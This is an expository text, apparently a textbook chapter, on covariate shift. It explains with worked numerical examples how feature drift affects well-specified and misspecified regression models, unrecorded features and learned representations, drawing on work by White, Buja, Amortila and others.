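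Ge and colleagues prove that for every method there is some true parameter value at which its expected excess risk is at least about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). The proof takes both feature distributions as given, so it covers even methods that are given the exact drift in the features. In this sense, no method beats ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, including methods that weight the training cases to resemble the new ones. The factor of 50 leaves a sizeable gap between the upper and lower bounds, although the classical theory of maximum likelihood closes it for very large samples.

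### Ten features and a thousand cases

Linear regression shows the size of the effect. Suppose the label is a weighted sum of ten features plus normal noise with variance 1. In training, the features are independent and standard normal. The model has ten coefficients and no intercept, and is fitted to 1,000 training cases.

Each estimated coefficient then has a random error with a variance of about 1/1,000. For a new case x, these coefficient errors add about ‖x‖²/1,000 to the expected squared error, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared feature values. For cases like the training cases, ‖x‖² averages 10, so the coefficient errors add about 0.01. If the mean of the features moves by a distance of 10 and their spread stays the same, ‖x‖² averages 10 + 10² = 110, and the coefficient errors add about 0.11.

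Ge and colleagues' formula gives a consistent result. In this model, the trace is d plus the squared distance the mean has moved, so the trace is 10 without drift and 110 with it. Their loss is half the squared error, so their expected excess risks are half as large.

| Distance moved by the feature mean | 1,000 training cases | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |
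| 3 | 0.019 | 0.0019 | 0.00019 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.0110 | 0.00110 |
| 30 | 0.910 | 0.0910 | 0.00910 |

So drift raises the risk even when the model is correctly specified. With 1,000 cases, a move of 10 multiplies the excess risk by eleven, and bringing it back to 0.01 would take eleven times as much training data. But the excess is still small next to the noise, which contributes 1 to the risk in every cell of the table, so the total risk rises only from about 1.01 to 1.11.

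A distance of 10 is a very large drift. At the centre of the new cases, the density ratio (deployment density divided by training density) is about 5 × 10²¹, and a thousand training cases would include none that are similar. Methods that weight training cases by this ratio would fail here, but the ordinary fit does well if the relationship is still linear that far out, because its ten coefficients determine the prediction everywhere.

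Feature drift can also help prediction. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation of every feature halves, ‖x‖² averages 2.5 and the excess falls from 0.010 to 0.0025, because the new cases are closer to the centre of the training data, where errors in the coefficients affect predictions less.

Drift can increase prediction error even when the feature that drifts has no influence on the label. Ge and colleagues show this for logistic regression by moving the new cases a distance r in a direction that has no effect on the label. The trace is still of the order of d + r². The coefficient for that direction has to be estimated from the data, so it comes out small rather than exactly zero, and the drift magnifies this error.

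Their guarantee for this case applies only above a minimum number of training cases, which grows like d⁴(1 + r⁶). With ten features (d = 10) and a move of r = 10, that is around ten billion cases, ignoring constant factors. They acknowledge that this minimum may be much higher than necessary, because it comes from a general method of proof. The linear example doesn't need this caution, because least squares allows an exact calculation, which replaces the 1,000 in the denominator with 989 and gives 0.0101 and 0.1112.

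### Are very large models correctly specified?

Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is becoming more realistic because modern applications often use models with an enormous number of parameters, which can represent almost any relationship. They call this setting "approximately" well-specified.

If they are right, the premise that the model class contains the true P(y|x) holds. But P(y|x) may still have changed, and the training data may be too few or may not determine P(y|x) where the new cases fall. A larger class makes both data requirements harder to meet. Even without drift, the excess risk grows with the size of the model, because the trace then equals the number of parameters, and with drift it can grow much faster.

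Take a single feature that is standard normal in training, with noise of variance 1 and 1,000 cases. The true relationship is a straight line. The class of straight lines is then correctly specified, and so are the classes of quadratic and cubic curves, since both contain every straight line. The trace formula gives these approximate values for the excess squared error:

| Model class | Coefficients | No drift | Feature mean moves by 3 |
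|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Quadratic curves | 3 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Cubic curves | 4 | 0.004 | 0.34 |

Without drift, the cubic class adds twice as much error as the straight lines, and either amount is negligible. After the drift, it adds about thirty times as much. The unnecessary terms in a cubic have small estimated coefficients, which do little harm when x is near zero, but at x = 3 they are multiplied by 9 and 27. These figures don't carry over to neural networks, which are not polynomials and whose training restrains them in ways that a parameter count doesn't capture. But the table does show that, under feature drift, a class that contains the true function can be a worse choice than a smaller class that also contains it.

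The theorems may not cover such models either. Ge and colleagues assume that the training loss has a single minimum and that the Fisher information matrices have no flat directions, and they leave relaxing these assumptions to future work. Large neural networks generally violate both, because many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. The results also concern models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. Ge and colleagues note that, for some infinitely flexible classes, other researchers have proved that the ordinary unweighted fit is not the best possible under covariate shift, even when the class contains the truth.

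Feature drift can also do harm when the class contains the true function only approximately. A function in the class might be very close to the truth on average over the training cases but far from it in a region where those cases were rare. If feature drift makes that region common, the function is no longer a good approximation.

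## How a model of the wrong form suffers from feature drift

The proof that one set of parameters is best for every feature distribution assumes that the model class contains the true relationship between features and labels. Otherwise, the model with the lowest average training error is accurate where training cases are common, in exchange for larger errors where they are rare. When feature drift makes the rare cases common, those larger errors contribute more to the average error, and another model in the class may become the best.

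### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the label is exactly x² for a feature x between 0 and 1, and the model class contains only straight lines. In training, x has density 2(1 − x), which falls from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1, so small values are more common than large ones.

The line with the lowest mean squared error passes through the averages of x and y, and its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of x. Under the training density, x, x² and x³ average 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10, so

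slope = (1/10 − 1/3 × 1/6) / (1/6 − 1/9) = 0.8

intercept = 1/6 − 0.8 × 1/3 = −0.1

The line 0.8x − 0.1 has an error of x² − 0.8x + 0.1 at each x. Its mean squared error under the training density is 1/300.

If large values of x become more common, so that its density is 2x, the averages of x, x² and x³ become 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The same calculation then gives a different best line, 1.2x − 0.3.

| Line | Mean squared error, training density 2(1 − x) | Mean squared error, deployment density 2x |
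|---|---|---|
| 0.8x − 0.1 | 1/300 | 1/60 |
| 1.2x − 0.3 | 1/60 | 1/300 |

The old line's error is five times what it was in training. At x = 1 the line predicts 0.7 but the true value is 1, which had little effect on the average error while such cases were rare. P(y|x) has not changed, and both densities cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so any value of x in the new cases could also have appeared in the training data.

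In the hospital example, the error rose from 10% to 25% only because the noise increased, so refitting could not have helped. This example has no noise. The class gap is 1/300 before and after the drift, and the fitting gap grows from zero to 4/300. Refitting on new cases would remove the fitting gap, but more training data from before the drift would not, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount of it.

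The old fit can become outdated without any rise in error, as in the earlier example of the cut-off classifier. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 in training, the best line is x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180. After the density changes to 2x, this line's error is still 1/180, but the line 1.2x − 0.3 would achieve 1/300.

### What a misspecified model converges to

The econometrician Halbert White studied this problem in the early 1980s. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to anything as data accumulate when the model is wrong, and whether the limit means anything. He found that it does converge to a well-defined limit, though not necessarily to the quantity the analyst wanted. The limit is the θ with the lowest expected log loss under the training distribution, which is the θ that minimises

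Σ P(x) KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x))

where p(·|x) is the true distribution of the label at x. With a misspecified model, no θ makes every term zero. Reducing the divergence at one x generally increases it at another, and P(x) sets the rate of exchange.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph on the subject, describes this as convergence to the best approximation to the truth rather than to the truth itself. For feature drift, it matters that this approximation is the best one under the distribution that produced the training data.

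Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in *Models as Approximations I* that, when the average of y at each x is fixed, the best linear least-squares approximation depends on the feature distribution if and only if that average is nonlinear in x. They note that White (1980) made the same observation in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*.

Buja and colleagues show that an old justification for ignoring P(x) when estimating a regression fails if the model is misspecified. The justification is that, if the model is correct, P(x) cancels out of any comparison between two parameter values, so it carries no information about the parameters. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls it "perilous" to rely on this argument when the model is misspecified.

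Two studies can therefore fit the same model to the same variables, get different coefficients, and both be right. Researchers who combine studies call this parameter heterogeneity, and Buja and colleagues suggest that it may come from different feature distributions combined with a misspecified model. In the example, a study with mostly small x would report a slope of 0.8, and one with mostly large x would report 1.2. Someone who compared only the slopes might conclude that the relationship had changed, and diagnose label drift when only the features had drifted. With several features the cause is much harder to find, because the studies may differ in how the features vary together, which doesn't show in summaries of each feature alone.

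A milder version of the effect occurs without drift. Two samples from the same distribution contain different values of x, so a line fitted to a curve comes out slightly different each time, even if the labels contain no noise. Buja and colleagues' formula for this variation gives a standard deviation of about 0.04 for the slope fitted to 100 noise-free cases from the training density. The drift moved the best slope by ten times as much.

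### Why the wrong form can look right

Buja and colleagues also point out that a model is more likely to look correct when the features cover a narrow range, because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval. For x spread evenly over an interval of width w, the best line fits x² with a mean squared error of w⁴/180, so making the interval a tenth as wide makes the error ten thousand times smaller.

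Noise in the labels makes such an error very hard to detect. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an analyst checks the straight line by adding an x² term. If x ranges from 0 to 1, a few dozen cases are more than enough to reveal the curve. If x ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, the analyst needs about 72,000 cases to expect the extra term to reach two standard errors. A model can therefore pass a test on the training data and still be badly wrong outside that range, though the line still fits well as long as new cases stay within it.

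### A definition of specification based on drift

*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) uses the converse of this result as a definition. A quantity estimated by a regression is well specified for a given P(y|x) if its value does not depend on P(x), which means that feature drift cannot change it. The slope of a least-squares line is well specified when the average of y is linear in x, and the slope of a line fitted by minimising absolute errors is well specified when the median of y is linear in x.

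This definition catches a problem that the usual one misses. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients to the squared error, which is a common way to prevent overfitting. Buja and colleagues show that its coefficients can depend on P(x) even if the true relationship is linear. Suppose y averages exactly x, the feature has mean zero, and the model has a single slope b and no intercept. With a penalty of b², the fitted slope is

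b = E[x²] / (E[x²] + 1)

If the standard deviation of x is 1, the fitted slope is 0.5, and if it is 3, the fitted slope is 0.9. The class contains the true line in both cases, but the penalty pulls the fit away from it, and how far depends on the spread of x. A model fitted to the narrow features has an excess squared error of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 on the wide ones, and refitting would reduce it to 0.09. Analysts usually weaken the penalty as they collect more data, so this effect fades with enough cases, but the error from fitting a line to a curve does not.

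Analysts can also use the definition to check a model without data from the deployment distribution. A well-specified coefficient stays the same, apart from sampling error, when the analyst gives more weight to training cases in one part of feature space. Buja and colleagues tried this on a linear regression for homelessness in 505 census tracts of Los Angeles. For each feature, they refitted the model nine times, each time giving most weight to tracts near a different point in that feature's range, and plotted how the feature's coefficient changed.

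The coefficient for the percentage of residents from minorities was negative when the fit gave more weight to tracts with low percentages, and positive when it gave more weight to tracts with high ones. The coefficient for the share of industrial buildings stayed nearly constant. So a drift towards tracts with more minority residents could reverse the sign of the minority coefficient, while a drift in industrial use alone would probably leave the industrial coefficient unchanged.

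White had earlier proposed formal tests that compare two weightings. According to the lecture notes *Additional Topics on Linear Regression*, he suggested putting the weight where the linear approximation is bad, to give the test more power. Buja and colleagues are less interested in whether a test detects misspecification, because in their experience it is nearly universal, and the plots show what kind it is. But neither the tests nor the plots can show anything about regions with almost no training cases.

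### How much a small error can grow

In the example of the curve, the error grew by a factor of five. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, asked how large such a factor can get when the class is only slightly wrong. They measure error as the average squared distance between a prediction and the true mean of y, which leaves out the noise. Two numbers describe the problem:

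- ε is the worst-case misspecification. Some function in the class is within ε of the true mean at every x.
- C is the largest value of the density ratio, which says how many times more common any feature value can become.

The function that is within ε everywhere has an error of at most ε² under any feature distribution whatever. One might hope that least squares would do about as well. Instead, Amortila and colleagues prove that with n training cases and a class of |F| functions, its error under the deployment distribution is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

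C ε² + C log(|F|/δ) / n

The second term is the error due to limited data, and it disappears as n grows, while the first term remains. The paper calls this misspecification amplification, because the first term multiplies the unavoidable error ε² by the density ratio.

Least squares can actually make the error described by the first term. Amortila and colleagues construct a case in which its error, even with unlimited data, is as close to Cε² as one likes. In the version with C = 25 and ε = 0.05, the label is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so the true mean is 0.5 at every x. In training, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and after the drift it is uniform between 0 and 0.04. The class contains only two functions. One predicts 0.55 everywhere. The other predicts 0.74 when x is below 0.04 and the correct value, 0.5, everywhere else.

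| Function | Training error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 everywhere | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.74 below 0.04, 0.5 elsewhere | 0.0023 | 0.0576 |

Least squares returns the second function because its training error is slightly lower. All of that function's error lies in the 4% of the feature range where every new case will fall, so its error after the drift is 25 times its training error and 23 times the other function's error.

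This is a worst case with an artificial class, and Amortila and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice. A large density ratio does not necessarily mean a large increase in error. In the example of the curve, the ratio is x/(1 − x), which has no upper limit as x approaches 1. Their bound therefore does not apply, but the error rose only fivefold. The worst drift for that line would gather all the cases near x = 1, where the line is off by 0.3, and raise its mean squared error to almost 0.09, or 27 times the training error.

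### Fitting without knowing where the drift will go

If the deployment distribution is known, one remedy is to weight the training cases by the density ratio. Amortila and colleagues wanted a method that needs no information about that distribution. They start from the observation that the bad function in the table won only because it was slightly better over the 96% of the range where both functions were nearly right. It would have lost if the comparison had covered only the region where the two differ substantially.

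Their algorithm, disagreement-based regression, makes all its comparisons this way. It chooses the function f that minimises

max over g of (1/n) Σ 1[|f(x_i) − g(x_i)| ≥ τ] × [(f(x_i) − y_i)² − (g(x_i) − y_i)²]

The sum runs over the training cases. The first factor is 1 when f and g differ by at least a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and the second is f's squared error minus g's. The score of f is the largest value of this sum over all g in the class, so a high score means that some other model predicts much better than f on the cases where the two differ by at least τ.

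In the example, τ = 3ε = 0.15. The two functions differ by 0.05 over most of the range, which is less than τ and so does not count. The comparison therefore depends only on the region below x = 0.04, where they differ by 0.19. The constant 0.55 is better there, so it wins with no defeats.

With τ = 3ε, Amortila and colleagues prove that the error under the deployment distribution is, with high probability, at most

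17 ε² + a term of the order of C log(|F|/δ) / n

The misspecification term no longer contains the density ratio. The 17 comes from adding two contributions. Cases where the chosen function is within 4ε of the truth contribute at most 16ε². With enough data, larger errors are so rare in training that even multiplying them by C adds little beyond one more ε².

The corresponding term in their proof for least squares is 3Cε², so the new guarantee, with its constant of 17, is better only if some feature values become more than about six times as common. They can lower the 17 to 10, but then the data term shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. They also show how to choose τ from the data when ε is unknown.

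The more serious obstacle is computation. Amortila and colleagues do not expect the algorithm to be practical in its present form, because it compares every pair of functions and the threshold makes the objective jump as functions change. Their theorem also covers only finite classes of functions.

Simpler alternatives don't solve the problem. Averaging the two functions in the example with equal weights gives a prediction of 0.645 below x = 0.04. The error after the drift is about 0.021, which is smaller than 0.0576 but more than eight times the error of the constant 0.55. In the limiting case, where the bad function is off by √C ε, the average has an error of (√C + 1)²ε²/4, which grows with C. Minimising the largest error over the training cases also fails. If the label is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, it predicts 1/2 instead of the correct 1/4, because 1/2 is never off by more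 than 1/2.

The guarantee also depends on measuring misspecification at every x. If we know only that some function in the class is close to the truth on average over the training cases, no method that returns a member of the class is guaranteed to avoid amplification, because the class might contain only the bad function from the table. A low error on held-out training data offers little protection for the same reason, since it is also an average over the training distribution.

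When a line approximates the curve x², the smallest possible ε is 1/8, which the line x − 1/8 achieves. Its mean squared error is about 0.0073 under both densities, less than half the 1/60 that results from using the line that is best for the other density. But this is twice the error of the best line for each density, so protecting against an unknown drift reduces accuracy somewhat on the cases one already has.

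### Drift that a model causes, and later work

Amortila and colleagues apply their method to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from a record of past decisions. The program's own actions then change how often each situation occurs compared with the record, which causes feature drift. With least squares, the loss in performance from misspecification grows with ε√C. Disagreement-based regression reduces this to growth with ε alone, provided that the record covers every situation the learned behaviour could lead to, up to the factor C. Earlier researchers had proved that amplification is unavoidable under a weaker requirement on the record.

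Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study a related problem in models that generate sequences, such as text. These models learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. In training, the preceding tokens come from real text, but when the model generates text, they come from its own output, so early errors produce unfamiliar inputs for later predictions.

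For misspecified models, Rohatgi and Block ask how many times worse the learned model is than the best model in its class. With ordinary next-token prediction, this factor grows with the length of the sequence. They show that a more robust version can keep the growth roughly proportional to length, and that no objective of this type can do better. Other methods could in principle keep the factor constant, but they find that computation limits what is achievable. Disagreement-based regression has a similar weakness, in that the data suffice but nobody knows an efficient way to use them.

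A more flexible class of models can also help. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) proves that a family of kernel methods, which build a prediction from similarities between cases, still converges under feature drift when the true function lies outside the class. The result holds even if the density ratio is unbounded, provided the ratio's moments are finite and the method truncates extreme values. Amortila and colleagues remark that flexible methods in general can drive the misspecification error to zero as data accumulate, which a fixed class such as straight lines cannot do.

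*TILT* (2026) tests a correction on neural networks whose form is deliberately wrong. The correction remained the most stable of the methods compared and gained most when the shift was large. However, it used 1,024 unlabelled cases from the target distribution, plus 128 labelled ones to select settings, which makes the problem easier than correcting for drift in an unknown direction.

### Right about the average, wrong about the spread

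Whether a model is misspecified depends on what it has to predict. Suppose the average length of a hospital stay rises linearly with age, and stays vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1 day for patients under 60 and 2 days for older patients. The hospital fits a linear regression that assumes normal noise with the same standard deviation at every age. Nearly all the training patients are under 60, so the estimated standard deviation is about 1 day.

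Then older patients replace most of the younger ones. The predicted averages stay accurate because the true average is linear, and Buja and colleagues' result implies that in this case a change in P(x) does not move the best line. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 4, but all of the increase comes from noise in the outcomes.

The hospital's 95% prediction intervals are too narrow for the older patients. Each interval extends 1.96 estimated standard deviations, or 1.96 days, either side of the prediction. For the older patients, this is only 0.98 of the true standard deviation, and a normal variable falls within that distance of its mean about 67% of the time. About a third of the patients now fall outside their intervals, instead of the intended 5%.

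In Buja and colleagues' terms, the slope is well specified here but the noise variance is not. The regression estimates the variance as an average over the training patients, so the estimate changes with the mix of younger and older patients. If half the training patients had been older, the estimated standard deviation would have been about 1.58. The intervals would then have covered 99.8% of the younger patients and 88% of the older ones, which averages to 94%, close to the intended coverage. A drift towards either group would have moved the overall coverage away from 94% and revealed the problem.

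The usual formula for the coefficients' standard errors assumes that the average outcome is linear in the features and that the noise has constant variance. White's alternative, the sandwich estimator, remains valid in large samples when either assumption fails. In the Los Angeles data, the estimated effect of industrial buildings was 2.8 standard errors from zero by the usual formula and only 1.5 by White's. That coefficient was the most stable under reweighting, so a coefficient can be fairly safe from drift even when its reported standard error is wrong.

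### When the wrong form does little harm

Drift reduces a misspecified model's error if the new cases fall where its approximation is good. The line 0.8x − 0.1 crosses the curve x² at about x = 0.155 and x = 0.645. If all new cases lie between 0.6 and 0.7, the line's mean squared error is 0.00022, a fifteenth of its training value. Refitting would still reduce the error to almost nothing, because the curve is nearly straight over such a short interval, but few applications would need the improvement.

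Drift is also harmless if it affects only a feature whose role the model represents correctly. Suppose the label is x₁² + x₂, the model is linear in both features, and the features are independent before and after the drift. If only x₂ drifts, the best coefficients and the error stay the same, because the model has the wrong form only in x₁.

Noise in the labels often adds more error than the misspecification does. If the labels in the curve example had noise with variance 1, the drift would raise the total error of the training line from 1.003 to 1.017. In simulations with misspecified models, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* likewise found that ordinary least squares remained competitive when the features explained little of the variation in the label and the training sample was small. Correcting for the drift helped more as the noise decreased.

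Small samples matter because extra coefficients have a cost, as the cubic curves showed earlier. Adding an x² term to the straight line removes the misspecification but incurs that cost. With noise of variance 1, the approximate excess errors relative to the true curve are:

| Model and training cases | No drift | After the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 100 cases | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| Quadratic, 100 cases | 0.030 | 0.090 |
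| Straight line, 1,000 cases | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| Quadratic, 1,000 cases | 0.003 | 0.009 |

With 100 training cases, the model of the wrong form predicts better than the model of the right form, but with 1,000 it predicts worse. The two predict equally well at about 300 cases, whether or not the drift occurs, because the drift makes the error from leaving out the x² term and the error from estimating it both five times as large. The two errors grow by the same factor because only one term is missing. If several are missing, a drift can make one of them matter much more than the others, and the best choice of model then depends on where the new cases fall.

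## How an unrecorded feature turns feature drift into label drift

An analyst can add a missing x² term to a straight-line model because x is in the data, but can't add a feature that nobody recorded. Leaving out that feature can also change which kind of drift occurs, because P(y|x) depends on which features make up x.

### Averaging over the missing feature

Let u be an unrecorded feature that influences the label. Cases with the same x can have different values of u, so their label distribution is an average:

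P(y|x) = Σ P(u|x) P(y|x, u)

The sum runs over the values of u. The weight P(u|x) is how common each value is among cases with the same x, and P(y|x, u) is how the label depends on both features. If P(u|x) changes and P(y|x, u) does not, somebody who records both features has a pure feature drift. But P(y|x) has generally changed, so for somebody who records only x, the same event is a pure label drift if P(x) stayed fixed and a full concept drift if it didn't.

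For example, let y = x + u, where u is 0 or 1. In training, 20% of the cases at every x have u = 1, so the best prediction from x alone is x + 0.2. Later the share rises to 60% at every x, and the average label becomes x + 0.6. Every prediction is now 0.4 below the average label at that x, which adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the mean squared error.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best prediction from x | x + 0.2 | x + 0.6 |
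| Noise, the variance of u | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Excess error of the old model | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total error of the old model | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Error of a model that uses x and u | 0 | 0 |

The mechanism y = x + u never changed. The model also still has the right form, because the true average of y is a straight line in x before and after the drift. The proof that one set of parameters is best for every feature distribution doesn't apply here, because it assumes P(y|x) stays fixed. Refitting on new labelled cases would remove the 0.16, but only recording u would remove the remaining 0.24.

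### When the omission is harmless

Leaving out u does not affect the classification of the drift if P(u|x) stays fixed. P(y|x) then stays fixed too, however much P(x) changes.

The overall frequency of u may still change. Suppose a hospital does not record chronic illness, which affects 10% of its younger patients and 40% of its older ones. If the share of older patients rises from a quarter to three quarters, the share of all patients with a chronic illness rises from 17.5% to 32.5%. The share within each age group stays the same, so a model that uses age faces a pure feature drift. If the hospital instead opened a clinic for chronic illness, the share within each age group would rise, and the model would face label drift.

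A fixed P(u|x) is sufficient but not necessary. When u has two values, the probability of a label y at a given x changes by

[Q(u=1|x) − P(u=1|x)] × [P(y|x, u=1) − P(y|x, u=0)]

This is zero if u has become neither more nor less common at that x, or if u makes no difference to the label there. When u has more than two values, changes can also cancel. If the chance of a long stay is 10%, 20% or 30% depending on u, replacing the middle group with equal numbers from the other two leaves the average at 20%.

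An analyst whose data lack u can't check P(u|x) directly, and so has to think about what caused the drift. Storkey, in his chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, uses smoking as a typical case of covariate shift. A model uses a person's recent smoking habits to predict their risk of lung cancer within five years, and then a public smoking ban changes those habits. Storkey argues that the prediction for any given habits should stay the same, but notes that he is ignoring possible confounders, other factors linked to both smoking and cancer.

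Past smoking could easily be such a factor, because records of recent habits do not distinguish people who never smoked from people who quit some time ago. Suppose, with invented figures, that the five-year risk is 0.1% for people who never smoked and 1% for former smokers. If the ban makes many people quit, the share of former smokers among people with no recent smoking might rise from 20% to 40%. The average risk in this group would then rise from 0.28% to 0.46%, and the old model would underestimate it.

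Storkey warns that when an unrecorded variable changes, P(y|x) may change with it, and that a model's good performance in a stable setting is no evidence that it will predict well after such a change.

### Hidden context

The idea is older than the current terms. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996), Widmer and Kubat call the unrecorded influence a hidden context. "Mild weather" means different temperatures in Siberia and Central Africa, so if a program learns the phrase from temperatures alone, the phrase's meaning will change when the speakers change. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing* gives two more examples, the lighting in image recognition and the speaker's accent in speech recognition.

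Widmer and Kubat also describe a system that Kubat built to share work among computers in a cluster. It had to learn which machines were overloaded, so that they could pass work to others. Whether a machine was overloaded depended on the kind of programs it was running, such as how often they used the disk and how much memory they needed. The system's only inputs were the lengths of the processor and disk queues, so the same queue lengths could mean overload at one time and not at another.

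Their algorithms deal with hidden context by learning only from a window of recent cases, which probably share the present context. One version shrinks the window by 20% if accuracy drops sharply or the learned description of the concept suddenly becomes more complicated. Another version stores old descriptions and tries them again when it detects a possible change, because contexts such as seasons come back.

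In the x + u example, a model trained on a window of recent labelled cases could learn the new average, x + 0.6. But this method needs the correct label soon after each prediction, and a narrow window may hold too few cases for a stable estimate. It also doesn't remove the noise from u.

Recording the context removes that noise if the context varies enough in the training data. In the x + u example, a fifth of the training cases had u = 1, so a model could learn the effect of u. If all the training cases come from one winter, a column for the season has the same value in every row, so a model can't learn anything about summer from it.

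The drift in x + u is virtual in the original sense of "virtual drift", which Gama and colleagues trace to Widmer and Kubat, because the data lack u and the mechanism stayed the same. In the modern sense it is real, because P(y|x) changed, but the choice of name doesn't affect the errors of a model that uses only x.

### A simulation with a dropped feature

Hornung and colleagues simulated the effect of dropping an influential feature when some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample. Survey designers often make selection unequal on purpose. To estimate the average number of employees per company, they may sample companies in proportion to revenue, because large companies affect the average most.

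In the simulation, the label is 5 + x₁ + x₂ plus normal noise with variance 1, and three other features have no effect. Most values of x₁ and x₂ are near zero, but a few are very large. Each case also has a size measure, equal to its label plus more noise, and its chance of selection is proportional to that measure. Hornung and colleagues drew 1% samples from populations of 10,000 to 100,000 cases. In a second version, they deleted x₂ after generating the labels.

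Selection depends on the label here, as it does with the fast cars on the motorway, so this is not pure feature drift, even with all the features recorded.

Hornung and colleagues fitted linear models and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They estimated each model's squared error by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to part of the sample and testing it on the rest. Then they compared the estimates with the true error on 200,000 new cases from the population.

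| Estimate of the error | All features recorded | x₂ deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, unweighted | Unbiased | Too high |
| Random forest, unweighted | Too high | Too high |
| Either model, weighted | Unbiased | Unbiased |

Deleting x₂ makes the label drift in the linear model much larger. If the labels at some x have mean m and variance v, selecting cases in proportion to their label raises the mean label in the sample to m + v/m. With all the features recorded, v is 1 and m is at least 5, so the mean rises by at most 0.2. Once x₂ is deleted, its variation becomes part of v. If the two parameters of its gamma distribution are shape and rate, x₂ has mean 1 and variance 10, so v is 11. At x₁ = 0, m is 6 and the mean label rises by 11/6 ≈ 1.83. About 1.67 of this rise occurs because the sample has too many cases with a large x₂, so most of the label drift is a change in P(u|x), where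 u is x₂.

The same approach gives the errors of a model that has learned the sample's mean label exactly:

| | All features, x₁ = x₂ = 0 | x₂ deleted, x₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean label in the population | 5 | 6 |
| Mean label in the sample | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Squared error in the sample | 0.96 | 41 |
| Squared error in the population | 1.04 | 14.4 |

Without x₂, the model's predictions for the population are much too high, yet its error there is far lower than the error estimated from the sample. The labels vary much more in the sample because it contains so many cases with a large x₂. The calculation gives a large gap between the two errors even with no error in the slope. Wrong slopes may also contribute, and Hornung and colleagues suggest that they are why the linear model does badly at large labels.

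They suggest a different cause for the random forests, whose error is higher on the sample than on the population even when x₂ is recorded. Forests adapt to each region separately, and probably predict poorly in regions where labels are large and training cases are few. The sample has more cases from such regions than the population does.

The weighted estimate divides each test case's loss by its probability of selection π:

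(1/N) Σ L(y, f(x)) / π

The sum runs over the sampled cases, and N is the size of the population. A case that was twice as likely to enter the sample counts half as much. This works without x₂ because each case has its own π, which reflects its label. Weights that depended only on the recorded features could not correct the distribution of labels at a given x₁, since all cases with that x₁ would get the same weight.

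These weights correct the estimate of the error but not the model. In the example, they would give the right figure of 14.4 instead of 41, but a model that predicted the population mean would have an error of only 11. Using the weights also requires knowing the selection probabilities, which a survey designer knows but an analyst whose data have drifted over time usually doesn't.

### Compressing the features

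Many models first compress the features into a shorter representation R(x). A neural network might turn the thousands of pixels in an image into a few hundred numbers and predict the label from those. Any information the compression discards acts like an unrecorded feature, even though it was in the original data. A pure feature drift in x can therefore become a label drift in R(x).

According to *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a representation R(x) is safe if it is sufficient, meaning that the label is independent of x given R(x). P(y|x) is then the same for all cases with the same R(x), so the mix of those cases can change without changing P(y|R(x)).

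They prove that a representation that is sufficient in the training distribution stays sufficient after the drift, and that P(y|R(x)) does not change. The proof requires the drift to be a pure feature drift in the original x, with a density ratio that lies between two positive constants. It requires no labels from the deployment distribution.

When a representation is not sufficient, Jiao and colleagues measure the damage for a yes-or-no label by

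b_R = E_Q |P(y=1|R(x)) − Q(y=1|R(x))|

The quantity b_R is the average change, over the new cases, in the probability of a positive label given R. Suppose a label is positive with probability 0.1 when u = 0 and 0.6 when u = 1, and that R keeps x and discards u. If the share of cases with u = 1 rises from 20% to 60% at every x, the probability given R rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so b_R is 0.2. The bound on the final model's excess risk includes a term proportional to b_R, and more training data cannot reduce that term for a given representation.

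A representation that is nearly sufficient in training may still be unsafe. If only one training case in a thousand had u = 1, discarding u would barely affect the training error, so a method designed to produce a short representation might well discard it. The probability given R would be about 0.10 in training, but if the share of cases with u = 1 then rose to 60%, it would be 0.40, and b_R would be about 0.30. Jiao and colleagues' general bound on b_R accounts for this by multiplying the average training error from compression by the largest density ratio.

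One remedy is to compute the density ratio before compressing. Jiao and colleagues point out that weights based on the original features remain valid for any fixed representation. When the share with u = 1 rises from 20% to 60%, those cases get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the others get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted probability of a positive label in the training data is then

0.2 × 3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

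which is correct for the new cases. Weights computed after compression would all equal 1, because the distribution of R(x) has not changed, and would leave the probability at 0.2. The drawback of the original features is that a density ratio is harder to estimate when there are many of them.

Jiao and colleagues prefer to learn a sufficient representation and compute the weights from it. Their method favours representations that depend strongly on the label, but their fastest convergence rates assume that the learned representation is exactly sufficient. They prove that the method finds a sufficient representation in a simple model where only one feature affects the label. The probability of selecting the wrong feature falls exponentially as the number of labelled cases grows. Comparable guarantees for general nonlinear representations remain an open problem.

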